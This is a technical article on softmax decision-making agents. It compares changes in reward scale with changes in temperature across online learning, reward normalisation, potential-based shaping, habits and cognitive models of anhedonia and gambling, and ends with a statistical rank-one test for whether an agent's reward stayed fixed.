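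In this literature the rate usually falls in proportion to 1/√t, so the temperature rises. Choices can still become less random, because the totals grow in proportion to t, so the rate times the total grows in proportion to √t.

Theorists judge such agents by their regret, which is the total payoff of the single best option minus the agent's expected total. Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Scale-Free Online Learning*, prove that with rates of 1/√t mirror descent can have regret of at least T/6 over T rounds, for any T of 120 or more. In their example, the first option pays 1 in every round for the first third of the time, and the second option pays 1 in every round after that. With 1,200 rounds, the log-odds of the first option against the second are:

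| After round | Dual averaging | Mirror descent |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20.0 | 38.6 |
| 800 | 0 | 22.0 |
| 1,200 | −11.5 | 9.3 |

Dual averaging switches to the second option at round 800, when the two options' total rewards are equal. Mirror descent still strongly prefers the first option at the end, although the second option's total reward is then twice as large, because it weights early rewards by the high learning rates used when they arrived. Always taking the second option would earn 800. Dual averaging earns about 796 and mirror descent about 399.

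*Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging* (Fang, Harvey and colleagues, 2020) gives the matching guarantee for dual averaging. With n options and a rate of 2√(log n / t), its regret over T rounds is at most √(T log n) for any payoffs between 0 and 1. For two options and 1,200 rounds, that bound is about 29.

The regret bounds of van der Hoeven and colleagues help explain the gap. The bound for the lazy version depends on how far the best option lies from the agent's starting probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while the bound for the greedy version depends on the largest such distance in any round. In the example, the agent starts at a distance of log 2, or 0.69, from always choosing the second option. By round 400 the distance is 38.6, and mirror descent has to reduce it at ever lower rates. Fang and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the √T guarantees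 for mirror descent, which require either a known number of rounds or a limit on these distances.

In dual averaging, the temperature schedule affects how strongly the agent prefers its favourite option, but the favourite is always the option with the highest total reward. In mirror descent, the schedule for the reward factor can also change which option is the favourite. Suppose the first option gives a reward each round for N rounds, and then the second gives the same reward instead. Dual averaging switches after another N rounds under any schedule. Mirror descent takes about 3N more rounds with a factor of 1/√t, but 0.41N if the factor grows in proportion to t. The order of the rewards matters for the same reason. Fang and colleagues note that when the rate varies, rearranging past rewards changes what mirror descent does next, but not what dual averaging does.

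### Closing the gap

Fang and colleagues repair mirror descent by moving the agent slightly back towards its starting point after every update, a step they call stabilisation. In one version the agent averages its current exponents with its starting ones, giving the current ones a weight of β_{t+1}/β_t. If every exponent starts at 0, the update becomes

X_{t+1} = (β_{t+1}/β_t)(X_t + β_t r_t) = (β_{t+1}/β_t)X_t + β_{t+1}r_t.

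This is the same ratio as in the delta rule, and it rescales the old payoffs to match the new rate. Dividing both sides by β_{t+1} shows that X/β is the sum of the payoffs, so the stabilised agent makes the same choices as dual averaging. The correction in any one round can be tiny. For example, with a rate of 1/√t, the starting exponents get a weight of about 0.12 per cent in the update after round 400. In the other version, the agent averages probabilities instead of exponents, and its regret satisfies the same bound.

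An older remedy, the doubling trick, keeps the rate constant for a block of rounds, then clears the agent's memory and starts a block twice as long at a lower rate. The two methods agree within each block because the rate is constant and the agent keeps no memory of earlier blocks. *Isotuning With Applications To Scale-Free Online Learning* (2021) proposes another correction, which makes the regret bound depend on the distance from the starting point instead of the largest possible distance. Orabona and Pál's counterexamples don't apply to the corrected method.

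Applying the current rate to all past rewards isn't always an advantage, though. *Parameter-free Mirror Descent* (2022) measures regret against a sequence of choices that may change over time. It modifies mirror descent to achieve an optimal bound on this regret, and shows that natural strategies from the family that includes dual averaging can't achieve similar results.

### Normalised rewards

Many reinforcement learning programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, σ_t, to keep them in a convenient range. The reward factor is then 1/σ_t, which changes with the estimate even though nobody chose a schedule.

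Suppose option A gives a reward of 2 while σ is 1, and a delta-rule agent learns a value of 2 for it. The agent then reaches a part of the task with larger rewards, and σ rises to 10. There it learns that option B gives a reward of 10, which the program stores as 1. Given a choice between the two, the agent prefers A, although A's reward is a fifth of B's. With η = 0.5 and σ fixed at 10, A's stored value falls to 1.1 after one more try and to 0.65 after two, so the agent starts to prefer B only after the second try. If the program had also rescaled its stored values each time σ changed, A's would have dropped to 0.2 immediately, and the agent would have been an ordinary softmax agent with inverse temperature β/σ_t.

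Orabona and Pál study both arrangements as scale-free algorithms, which make the same decisions if every loss is multiplied by the same positive constant. One of their algorithms divides the sum of past losses by a running measure of their size. The other, based on mirror descent, divides each loss by the measure's value when that loss arrives, and it fails in their example. There the measure is the square root of the sum of squared sizes. Every payoff has size 1, so the measure is √t after t rounds, which gives the rate of 1/√t. A running standard deviation uses an average instead of a sum, so if the spread of the rewards stays the same, σ_t and the factor both become nearly constant.

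Normalisation also cancels part of any reward factor that an engineer applies beforehand. If rewards average zero with a standard deviation of 1 and the engineer doubles them after 1,000 steps, the effective factor is 2 at first. By step 2,000 the running estimate of the standard deviation has risen to 1.58, which reduces the factor to 1.26, and by step 10,000 the factor is 1.04. An engineer who wants to imitate cooling by scaling the rewards would have to apply the factor after normalisation.

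### Reward sensitivity in depression

Researchers who fit learning models to people's behavior must decide whether to interpret a parameter as reward scale or as temperature. In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) studied why people with anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure that is common in depression, respond less to rewards. They wanted to know whether a reward means less to these people or whether they learn from it more slowly.

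The reanalysis covered 392 sessions by 313 people from six experiments that used the same kind of task. On each trial, a mouth appeared on a drawn face for a tenth of a second, and the participant pressed one of two keys to report whether it was long or short. Correct answers earned a reward 75 per cent of the time for one mouth and 30 per cent for the other, so anyone who was unsure did better to report the first. In the model, the participant learns by the delta rule, with each reward worth ρ. It also has a term for following the instructions and allows for doubt about which mouth appeared.

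The long-run value of an answer depends on ρ but not on the learning rate, so enough trials can separate the two. If an answer earns a reward three times in four and its value starts at 0, its expected value after five updates is 0.34 for a person with ρ = 2 and a learning rate of 0.05, and 0.31 for a person with ρ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. After 50 updates, the expected values are 1.38 and 0.75. Early choices depend mainly on the product of the two parameters, which helps explain why Huys and colleagues' estimates of them had a correlation of −0.41.

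People with more severe anhedonic symptoms had lower estimates of ρ (p = 0.005 after correction for multiple comparisons), but symptom severity had no significant link to the learning rate. In comparisons between groups, a difference in ρ explained major depression better than a difference in learning rate did. The reverse held for a low dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on the dopamine system. The evidence that the groups differ is weak, though, because neither kind of difference predicted the data much better than a model with no group difference (the Bayes factors were 3 or less).

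The model has no free temperature. Huys and colleagues acknowledge that an inverse temperature could substitute exactly for ρ and that they can't distinguish the two with their task. This is the constant-factor equivalence for the delta rule, since ρ stays the same throughout a session and the starting values are free to adjust. A lower ρ could therefore mean that rewards matter less to people with anhedonia or that these people choose more randomly. A higher temperature would also weaken the influence of the instructions, which might have helped separate the two explanations if the instructions mattered equally to everyone. But the model gives each person a separate instruction weight, which compensates for that effect.

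Later studies disagree with the original finding. *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* reports that, among participants with depression, greater anhedonia was associated with slower learning and greater sensitivity to outcomes. The trade-off between these two parameters may explain part of this result, because a slow learner with high sensitivity can behave much like a fast learner with low sensitivity. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* reports no impairment and describes the link between self-reported anhedonia and reward behaviour as unclear.

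### A temperature schedule for gamblers

Busemeyer and Stout's 2002 model of the Iowa gambling task lets the temperature change during the session. The player repeatedly picks cards from four decks. Two decks offer large wins but even larger losses over time, while the other two offer smaller wins and leave the player ahead. People in several clinical groups keep picking from the bad decks, and the model distinguishes three possible reasons. They may give too little weight to losses, rely too much on recent cards, or choose erratically.

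The first of these changes the reward direction, because the decks differ in their mix of wins and losses. The second is the learning rate of a delta rule. For the third, the model multiplies the learned values on trial t by an inverse temperature of

β_t = (t/10)^c.

With c = 1, β rises from 0.1 on the first trial to 1 on the tenth and 10 on the hundredth. With c = 0, it stays at 1. With c = −1, it falls from 10 to 0.1, and the player's choices become less consistent with the learned values.

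Researchers usually attribute a negative c to tiredness, boredom or loss of interest. Loss of interest, at least, is arguably a change in motivation, so the label "choice consistency" leaves unclear whether the player became more random or stopped caring about the winnings. The formula also sets β to 1 on the tenth trial for everyone, so there is no separate parameter for a player who is unusually erratic throughout. The fit may express that difference through c or the other two parameters instead. Later versions of the model often use a constant β.

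The schedule multiplies all the learned values at once, so it represents a changing temperature. A model with a changing reward factor would instead multiply each win and loss by (t/10)^c before the player learns from it. The two models' predictions can differ considerably. Suppose c is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and a player draws from one deck on every fourth trial and gains 1 each time. By trial 100, that deck's exponent is about 9.3 with a changing temperature and about 6.7 with a changing reward factor. A session of 100 trials could contain some evidence about which of the two changed, although a different learning rate or loss weight might account for much of the difference. Fitting only the temperature schedule can't reveal that evidence, because it doesn't compare the two models.

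## Adding constants, shaping terms and fixed biases to the reward

Raising β magnifies every difference in reward, including differences from reward offsets (quantities added to the reward). An agent with growing rewards therefore matches a cooling agent only if its offsets grow with the rest of the reward or never affect its choices. Some offsets seem to have no effect on choices at a constant scale but do affect them when the scale changes.

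### Constants shared by every action

In a one-step choice, a constant common to all actions cancels from the log-odds, as before. The same holds for a planner if the task lasts a fixed number of steps. Suppose every action at step t earns an extra k_t, whatever the state. At the last step, T, every action's value rises by k_T. A constant passes straight through the soft value:

(1/β) log Σ exp(β(Q + k)) = k + (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ).

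So the soft value of every state at the last step rises by k_T too, and every action's value at the step before rises by k_{T−1} + γk_T. Repeating this for each earlier step shows that all actions available at a given step gain the same amount. This is true for any β, so it still holds if the temperature changes at every step, whether or not the agent foresees the changes.

In an endless task, adding a constant k to every reward raises the value of every action by the same amount, k/(1 − γ), so the policy does not change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, list this as a basic property of agents with entropy in their objective. An engineer can therefore add the constant before or after scaling the reward and get the same policy.

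However, the constant has to be the same in every state. If every action in one room of a maze earns the same bonus, the odds between those actions don't change in a one-step choice, but a planner will walk to the room to collect the bonus.

### When the agent can end the episode

A common constant also stops cancelling when the agent's actions determine how many steps it takes. Suppose an agent can stop and receive 0, or continue, for no immediate reward, to a state with four actions. Each of the four pays −1 and ends the episode. The agent doesn't discount, its values include entropy, and it plans for a constant temperature. The soft value of continuing is

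−1 + (1/β) log 4.

Multiplying by β gives the log-odds of continuing against stopping, log 4 − β. The log-odds are 0.39 at β = 1 and −0.61 at β = 2, so cooling reverses the agent's preference although no reward has changed. At the higher temperature, the entropy bonus for choosing among four actions exceeds the 1 they subtract from the reward, and at the lower temperature it does not.

Now think of the −1 as a charge for the extra step, added to four actions that would otherwise pay nothing.

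| Agent | Log-odds of continuing | Probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.39 | 59.5% |
| β = 2 | −0.61 | 35.1% |
| β = 1, whole reward doubled, charge included | −0.61 | 35.1% |
| β = 1, reward doubled before the charge is added | 0.39 | 59.5% |
| β = 1 or 2, with 1 added to every reward | 1.39 | 80.0% |

Doubling the whole reward, including the −1, reproduces the cooling agent's behavior. If the engineer doubles the reward first and then subtracts 1, the agent's behavior doesn't change, because the reward being doubled is zero. In general, if an offset k per step stays fixed while the rest of the reward is scaled up, the agent's log-odds differ from the cooling agent's by (β_t − β_0)k for every extra step that one option involves.

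In the last row, a supposedly "harmless" constant has removed the penalty for continuing. Stopping now gives a reward of 1, and continuing gives 1 on the first step and 0 on the second, so the two options differ only in entropy. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker case, a grid in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 1 to every reward makes the total reward zero under every policy. An agent that counts only rewards then has no reason to prefer one route to another, and an agent that also values entropy has a reason to keep wandering.

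*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) shows how much can depend on whether an episode ends. Simulated robots were trained to run in two versions of the same task. In the episodic version, a fall ended the rewards the agent was maximising. In the continuing version, a fall brought a 10-point penalty and returned the robot to the start, where it continued earning rewards. The humanoid robot trained with SAC, the maximum-entropy algorithm, fell 1.4 times in 10,000 steps after episodic training and 163.5 times after continuing training, but it earned more per step after continuing training (8.0 against 6.2). Adding a positive constant to every reward would make falling worse in the episodic version, because a fallen robot stops collecting it, but the constant would cancel in the continuing version, because the robot collects it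 whether or not it falls.

The penalty for a fall is an offset that an engineer might forget to scale. When Wan and colleagues raised it from 1 to 100, the SAC humanoid's falls dropped from 215 to 2 per 10,000 steps, while its reward per step, excluding the penalty, hardly changed. Keeping the penalty at 100 and multiplying the running reward by 100 would reverse that change, apart from overall scale. The agent would then probably fall more often, which would not look like the effect of lowering the temperature.

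### Shaping rewards that cancel

Designers often add rewards for progress, since an agent that earns something only at the goal may take a long time to find it. Careless additions change what the agent should do. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form that doesn't. The designer gives every state a potential Φ(s), a rough guess at how good the state is, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. An agent that walks in a circle gets back exactly what it paid, after discounting.

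For the annealed agent, the proof is again a matter of working backwards. Suppose that shaping lowers the soft value of every state at the next step by its potential. Then the value of action a in state s becomes

r + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

The potentials of the next states cancel, so the value of every action in s falls by the same Φ(s) and the odds between actions don't change. Lowering every action's value by a constant lowers the soft value by that constant, so V(s) also falls by Φ(s), and the same argument applies to the step before. This works for any β_t. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) states the same relation for ordinary optimal values.

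The recursion starts at the end of an episode, where V is zero, so Φ must be zero there too. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits this requirement to Grześ. This condition explains why adding a constant is safe in some tasks and not in others. A constant k is the shaping reward for a potential of −k/(1 − γ) in every state. An endless task has no final state, so the condition doesn't apply. If an episode can end early, the shaping reward on the last step must be −Φ, or k/(1 − γ), instead of k. With k = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent would have to receive 10 on the last step to make up for the constants it will no longer receive.

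For a softmax planner in a fixed environment, shaping is also the only offset that leaves the policy unchanged. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a task of fixed length at a fixed temperature, two rewards lead to the same policy in every state exactly when they differ by shaping, where the potential may depend on the time step. Cao and colleagues count how many numbers the policy leaves undetermined in endless tasks. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards but only 30 independent choice probabilities, which leaves 10 numbers, the values of the states, that can be chosen freely. Far more offsets leave the policy unchanged when an agent always takes its best action, since they only need to keep that action best.

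### Shaping under a changing factor

Suppose the engineer multiplies the shaped reward by a factor c_t that changes during the task. The discounted total of the shaping terms is then

Σ_t γ^t c_t (γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)).

Each later state appears twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves. Its potential has the weight γ^{t+1}c_t on arrival and −γ^{t+1}c_{t+1} on departure, so the sum equals

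−c_0Φ(s_0) + Σ_t γ^{t+1}(c_t − c_{t+1})Φ(s_{t+1}).

If c_t is constant, only the first term remains, and the agent can't influence it. If c_t grows, the agent loses more reward on leaving a high-potential state than it gained on arriving. An agent that foresees the growth will avoid these states, even though the designer marked them as good.

Suppose an agent at β = 1 chooses between going to X and going to Y, and leaves after one more step. All rewards are zero and there is no discounting, so it chooses each half the time. Shaping with a potential of 1 at X and 0 at Y adds a reward of 1 for going to X and −1 for leaving it. These cancel, so the choice probabilities stay the same. If the reward factor rises from 1 to 3 between the two steps, however, the rewards become 1 and −3. The agent's log-odds of choosing X fall to −2, and it goes there 11.9 per cent of the time. Without shaping, the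 same factor would multiply only zeros and leave the agent indifferent. If the agent cools instead, with β rising from 1 to 3, it is indifferent with or without shaping.

The two rewards were equivalent at any constant scale, yet they give different agents once the scale grows. "The reward tripled" is therefore an incomplete description of a planning agent until someone says which of the equivalent rewards tripled, whereas "the inverse temperature tripled" has no such ambiguity. (An agent that expects the present factor to last always plans with a constant scale, so it isn't affected.)

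For any cooling schedule, one of the equivalent rewards does make growth match cooling. Use the cooling agent's own soft value as the potential, V_t(s), which may vary with time. Multiplying the shaped reward by β_t and averaging over the next state gives

β_t(r + γE[V_{t+1}(s′)] − V_t(s)) = β_t(Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s)) = log π_t(a),

where π_t is the cooling agent's policy. As with the language model, a planner with inverse temperature 1 and log-probabilities as its rewards chooses with exactly those probabilities. Like the penalty on next states that repairs the equivalence for a foreseen schedule, this potential requires solving the cooling agent's problem first.

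An engineer who only wants shaping to stay harmless has an easier option, which is to scale the potential instead of the shaping term. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential may change with time if the reward uses each state's potential at the moment of the visit. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) writes this as γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t). With a potential of c_tΦ(s), the shaping term becomes

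γc_{t+1}Φ(s′) − c_tΦ(s),

and the sum telescopes again. In the example, going to X now pays 3 and leaving it costs 3. The correction multiplies the arrival payment by the next step's factor and leaves the departure charge as it was.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attaches two conditions to the result. First, in an endless task the potentials must be bounded, which rules out a factor that grows without limit. (The leftover term still vanishes if the factor is multiplied by less than 1/γ per step, which allows growth of about 1 per cent at γ = 0.99.) Second, if the potential depends on more than time, such as the agent's current value estimates or stored experience, the guarantee covers only an enlarged problem whose states include that information. This second condition applies to a factor of 1/σ_t from a running normaliser, because the factor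 depends on the rewards the agent has received.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method by Behboudian and colleagues that accepts arbitrary shaping advice, which may change the best policy, and shrinks that advice during training until only the original reward is left. Until then, the reward direction changes from step to step, so neither a temperature schedule nor a single reward factor describes the agent's behavior.

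### Habits and reference policies

An offset can also sit beside the reward, in the choice rule itself. Suppose an agent has a habit of picking certain actions, which adds α(a) to the exponent:

log [π(a)/π(b)] = β_t(Q(a) − Q(b)) + α(a) − α(b).

The choice rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues has this form. Their α(a) is an initial bias, perhaps from memory or visual salience, and the changing noise level divides only the utility. The bias alone determines the choice when there is no time to deliberate, but with unlimited time the person picks the best option whatever the bias. If α(a) is the logarithm of a reference policy's probability, as in Ortega and Braun's trees, the agent starts from that policy and moves away from it as β rises.

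Multiplying the reward by c multiplies Q but not α, exactly as raising β does, so the one-step equivalence survives. It fails if the engineer lowers a sampling temperature that divides the whole exponent, habit included. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B but the habit favours B by 2, and that β starts at 1:

| Multiplier | Probability of A if it applies to the value only | Probability of A if it applies to the whole exponent |
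|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 99.97% | under 0.01% |

The temperature falls down the table in both columns, but the agent ends up favouring A in one and B in the other. If the multiplier applies only to the value, A's higher value eventually outweighs the agent's habit of choosing B. Multiplying the whole exponent scales the habit too, so the agent chooses B, which it already preferred, more and more often. Changing only the reward would give a 4.7 per cent probability of choosing A only if A were worth 1 less than B instead of 1 more.

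A standing preference for B can also be part of the reward, as a bonus of 2 for choosing B. At β = 1, the bonus and the habit produce the same choice probabilities. As the agent cools, the bonus's effect on choice grows with β while the habit's stays fixed, so the agent with the bonus follows the right-hand column and the agent with the habit follows the left. The habit is therefore equivalent to a bonus of 2/β_t, which shrinks as the agent cools.

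The agent that could stop or continue had log-odds of log 4 − β, which is the same formula with a bias of log 4 towards continuing. This bias comes from the entropy of the four actions, not from a term added to the reward. Because it doesn't grow with β, cooling could reverse the agent's preference. In a one-step choice without a bias, neither cooling nor a positive reward factor can reverse the preference.

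Shaping with advice about actions produces the same sort of bias. If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, each action's learned value is lower by its own Φ(s,a), and *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* has the agent add Φ(s,a) back before choosing. A softmax agent must add it to the learned value before multiplying by β. If it adds Φ(s,a) after multiplying, the correction is right at β = 1 and too small at every higher β.

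### Constants as starting values

A common constant that has no effect on a planner can matter a great deal to a learner. If every reward gains a constant k, subtract k from both sides of the delta rule:

(Q − k) ← (Q − k) + η(r − (Q − k)).

Q − k therefore updates as Q would under the original rewards, but starts k lower. A positive constant acts like pessimistic starting values, and a negative one like optimistic ones. When the agent also learns from discounted future values, the starting point moves by k/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 a constant of 8 amounts to starting 800 lower.

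Suppose A and B both pay 1, both values start at 0, β is 1, η is 0.5, and the agent has tried A once:

| Constant added | Stored value of A | Stored value of B | Probability of A next |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1.5 | 0 | 18.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 62.2% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 92.4% |

With the negative constant, trying an action lowers its value, so the agent tends to switch. With the positive one, it tends to repeat the first action it tried. The effect disappears once both values have settled, but it returns when the reward factor grows. If the agent learns both values fully, every reward is then doubled, constant included, and the agent takes A once more, the probabilities of choosing A next are again 18.2, 62.2 and 92.4 per cent. A cooling agent with the same settled values would choose A half the time in all three cases.

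*Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021) cites the general version of this result, that learning with a shaping reward is equivalent to starting the values at the potential. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea for constants to neural networks and tests it in three settings, with ten runs each. The extension assumes that predicted values for unfamiliar actions stay near zero, which holds exactly for a table of values but only roughly for a network.

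Their first setting was learning from a fixed set of recorded data, where an agent can't check its guesses, so optimism about untried actions is dangerous. Adding a constant to the reward, usually 8, improved two standard algorithms in all the tests, and negative constants made them worse. The best constant varied by dataset, with 1 working better than 8 on one and 50 working better than 8 on another.

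In the second setting, they trained three value networks on the same experience with constants of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and picked one at random to guide the policy. This beat TD3, the algorithm they started from, on all five simulated robots. In the third setting, exploration, a constant of −0.5 helped an ordinary Q-learning network in a car-on-a-hill task and four small mazes. Sun and colleagues also explained why a popular novelty bonus had hurt such networks. The bonus begins at about 1 everywhere, so at first it acts as a positive constant and discourages exploration. The bonus helped after they subtracted enough to keep it negative.

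These results fit the theory, but the derivation assumes that adding a constant doesn't change the problem, and it can when episodes end early, as they can in several of these tasks. A penalty of 0.5 per step encourages an agent to leave a maze quickly, and a bonus of 8 per step encourages a robot to stay upright if falling ends the episode, so some of the gains may have come from these incentives. Most of the agents also took the highest-valued action instead of choosing by softmax, which makes them more sensitive to small gaps between stored values. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) notes the practical advantage that shifting the reward gives a designer optimistic values without setting the network's initial parameters.

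Large constants cause a different problem because they make the differences between values harder to learn. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that cycles through three states and earns 3 once per round. At γ = 0.99 the states' values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Only the differences matter for choosing, but the agent has to learn the common 100 separately for each state, and errors that are small relative to 100 can exceed the differences. Naik and colleagues propose reward centering, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward and leaves values of 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

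In one experiment, the agent accepted or rejected jobs arriving at a group of servers. Adding −8, −4, 4 or 8 to all rewards made ordinary Q-learning behave very differently in each case, while the centered version learned at about the same rate in all of them. At γ = 0.99, the typical learned value was 268 without centering and 0.42 with it.

Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in 15 continuing robot tasks, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged, and trained four algorithms on each task for 3 million steps. They then subtracted the 100 and measured how much each final policy improved on random behaviour. The constant reduced this improvement in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. SAC lost 21 per cent of the improvement on the one-legged hopper and 55 per cent on the simulated cheetah, and it did worse than random on the humanoid. The constant was far larger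 than the 4 to 13 points per step that most agents earned in the running tasks.

Subtracting 100 from the rewards hurt performance similarly. If optimism had been the main influence, a large negative constant should have encouraged exploration, so at this size the difficulty of learning the constant seems to matter more than its sign. Centering the rewards made the algorithms insensitive to such offsets. A growing reward factor also scales up any constant common to all the rewards, and centering would remove that part of its effect once the running average has caught up.

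## Changes in what the reward favours

Multiplying a reward by a positive factor scales all its differences between actions by that factor. A reward can also change so that some differences grow more than others or change sign, as when a commuter who cared only about speed starts to care about scenery. In one-step choices without a habit, no temperature schedule can reproduce such a change.

If a softmax agent with inverse temperature β assigns fixed values of 2, 1 and 0 to actions A, B and C, the log-odds of A are β against B and 2β against C. Cooling multiplies both by the same positive factor, so it can't change their 1 to 2 ratio or reverse a preference. With values of 2, 1.5 and 0, the log-odds are 0.5β and 2β, a ratio of 1 to 4. If an agent's log-odds move from the first ratio to the second, the relative sizes of its reward differences have changed, whether or not its temperature has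 too.

The change is easy to miss in the choice probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: values 2, 1, 0 and β = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| After cooling: values 2, 1, 0 and β = 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| After a change of direction: values 2, 1.5, 0 and β = 3.75 | 86.7% | 13.3% | 0.05% |

Cooling and the change of direction produce the same rise in how often the agent takes its favourite action, so an observer who recorded only that frequency could not tell them apart. The clearest difference is in action C, which the agent takes about 33 times as often after cooling as after the change of direction.

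Cooling can also make an action's probability rise and then fall, which can look like a change in what the reward favours. If actions A, B and C have values of 2, 1.9 and 0, cooling from β = 0 to β = 2 raises B's probability from 33 to 45 per cent, although B is never the best action. By β = 20 it has fallen to 12 per cent. Cooling can't make good outcomes rarer, however. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, for a fixed utility function, the noise never rises over time if and only if the probability of getting an option above any given utility level never falls. In this example, the combined probability of A and B rises from 67 to 99 per cent and then to nearly 100, and A's probability rises throughout.

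### The rank-one test

To check every ratio at once, arrange the log-odds in a matrix with one row for each time and one column for each pair of actions. If the reward is fixed, the entry for time t and the pair a, b is

β_t × (u(a) − u(b)).

Every row is then a multiple of the same list of reward differences, so the matrix has rank one. Equivalently, for any two rows and any two columns, the products of the diagonally opposite entries are equal. In the table above, the starting row of log-odds is (1, 2) and cooling turns it into (2, 4), so the products 1 × 4 and 2 × 2 are equal. The change of direction turns it into (1.875, 7.5), so the products are 1 × 7.5 = 7.5 and 2 × 1.875 = 3.75, which are not equal.

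The columns can come from different states, as long as the choices are one-step and the temperature is the same in every state at any given time. An observer can therefore compare the log-odds of A against B in one state with those of D against E in another. With T times and m independent columns, a fixed reward imposes (T − 1)(m − 1) conditions on the log-odds.

Besides rank one, the test requires every column to keep its sign. If the log-odds were (1, 2) on the first day and (−1, −2) on the last, the matrix would have rank one, but the agent would have come to favour the action it was originally least likely to choose, which only a negative β could explain. Any matrix of nonzero log-odds that meets both requirements is consistent with a fixed reward. The first row can serve as the reward differences, with β starting at 1, and β at each later time is then the number that multiplies the first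 row to give that time's row.

The rank of the matrix is the minimum number of separate schedules needed to explain the changes. Suppose an agent pursues money and safety, and the weight on each follows its own schedule. Each row of the matrix is then a weighted sum of the same two lists of differences, so the rank is at most two. An observed rank of three would require at least three schedules.

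With two actions in one state, the matrix has a single column and there are no conditions, so only a change of sign can rule out a fixed reward.

### How much data the test needs

The observer has to estimate the log-odds from counts of the agent's actions. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of times the agent took A and B, the estimated log-odds are log(n_A/n_B), with a standard error of about √(1/n_A + 1/n_B). Because of this error, an estimated matrix almost never has rank exactly one, even if the true matrix does.

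The observer therefore needs to test whether the departure is larger than chance would produce, usually by fitting the choices twice, once with separate log-odds at each time and once with a fixed reward and a free β_t. If the reward is fixed and the counts are large, twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (T − 1)(m − 1) degrees of freedom. A large value is evidence against a fixed reward.

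The percentage of variation that a fixed reward explains is a poor substitute for this test, because large entries dominate the sum of squares and a single direction can fit them closely. For example, the best rank-one approximation to the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (1.875, 7.5) leaves only 0.3 per cent of the sum of squares unexplained, although the ratio of the second entry to the first doubles from 2 to 4.

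Cooling also makes the test harder to run, because the ratios then depend on actions the agent rarely takes. Suppose the observer has 100 late choices from the agent in the table. After cooling, the expected number of choices of C is 1.6, and there is a 20 per cent chance that C never appears. After the change of direction, that chance is 95 per cent. A record without C is therefore only weak evidence of which change occurred.

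An observer who can change which options are available can distinguish the two agents much more easily by removing A. The cooled agent then chooses C over B 11.9 per cent of the time, while the agent with the new reward does so 0.4 per cent of the time. The probability that the cooled agent never chooses C in 100 such choices is about three in a million.

A change of sign needs careful checking too. If an agent picks A 55 times out of 100 one week and 45 the next, each figure is only one standard error from an even split, so the true preference may never have reversed. With 400 choices a week and the same percentages, each figure would be two standard errors away.

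### Separating habit, reward and noise

The test so far assumes that the agent has no habit. For an agent with a habit, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues determine exactly which records fit a fixed reward. In their notation, option a has the exponent u(a)/λ(t) + α(a) at deadline t, where u is the fixed utility, λ(t) is the noise and α is the initial bias (the habit).

They illustrate the model with four QR codes, which have 229, 242, 232 and 248 black squares. A person picks one and receives a euro for each black square in it. Choices made with no time to look, or with unlimited time, don't reveal how much better one code is than another. With a few seconds, the person makes mistakes, and is more likely to pick 242 by mistake than 229. If each square is worth the same and there is no initial bias, the log-odds of choosing the best code over the codes with 242, 232 and 229 squares are in the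 ratio 6 to 16 to 19 at every deadline. Three research assistants who were each given ten minutes to count the squares got three different sets of numbers.

To remove the bias, the researchers subtract the log-odds at time 0, when there is no deliberation, from those at time t. They call the result the weight of evidence:

w_t(a,b) = (u(a) − u(b))/λ(t).

Under their theorem, choices follow the model if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The first three require that, at every deadline, each option has a positive probability of being chosen over any other, Luce's Choice Axiom holds, and choice probabilities vary continuously with the options. The fourth, Intensity Consistency, requires the weights of evidence to keep the same order at every deadline. Two other conditions can replace it. Preference Consistency requires that if an option is more likely to be chosen over another after some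 deliberation than with none, the same is true at any longer deadline. Ease Consistency requires that a comparison harder than another stays harder.

Intensity Consistency constrains only the order of the weights, but this is enough to fix their ratios because the theorem assumes a continuum of options, such as different amounts of juice. Some option therefore always lies halfway in value between any two others. Its weights against the two are equal in size at one deadline, so by the axiom they must be equal in size at every deadline. The same reasoning applies to quarters, eighths and so on.

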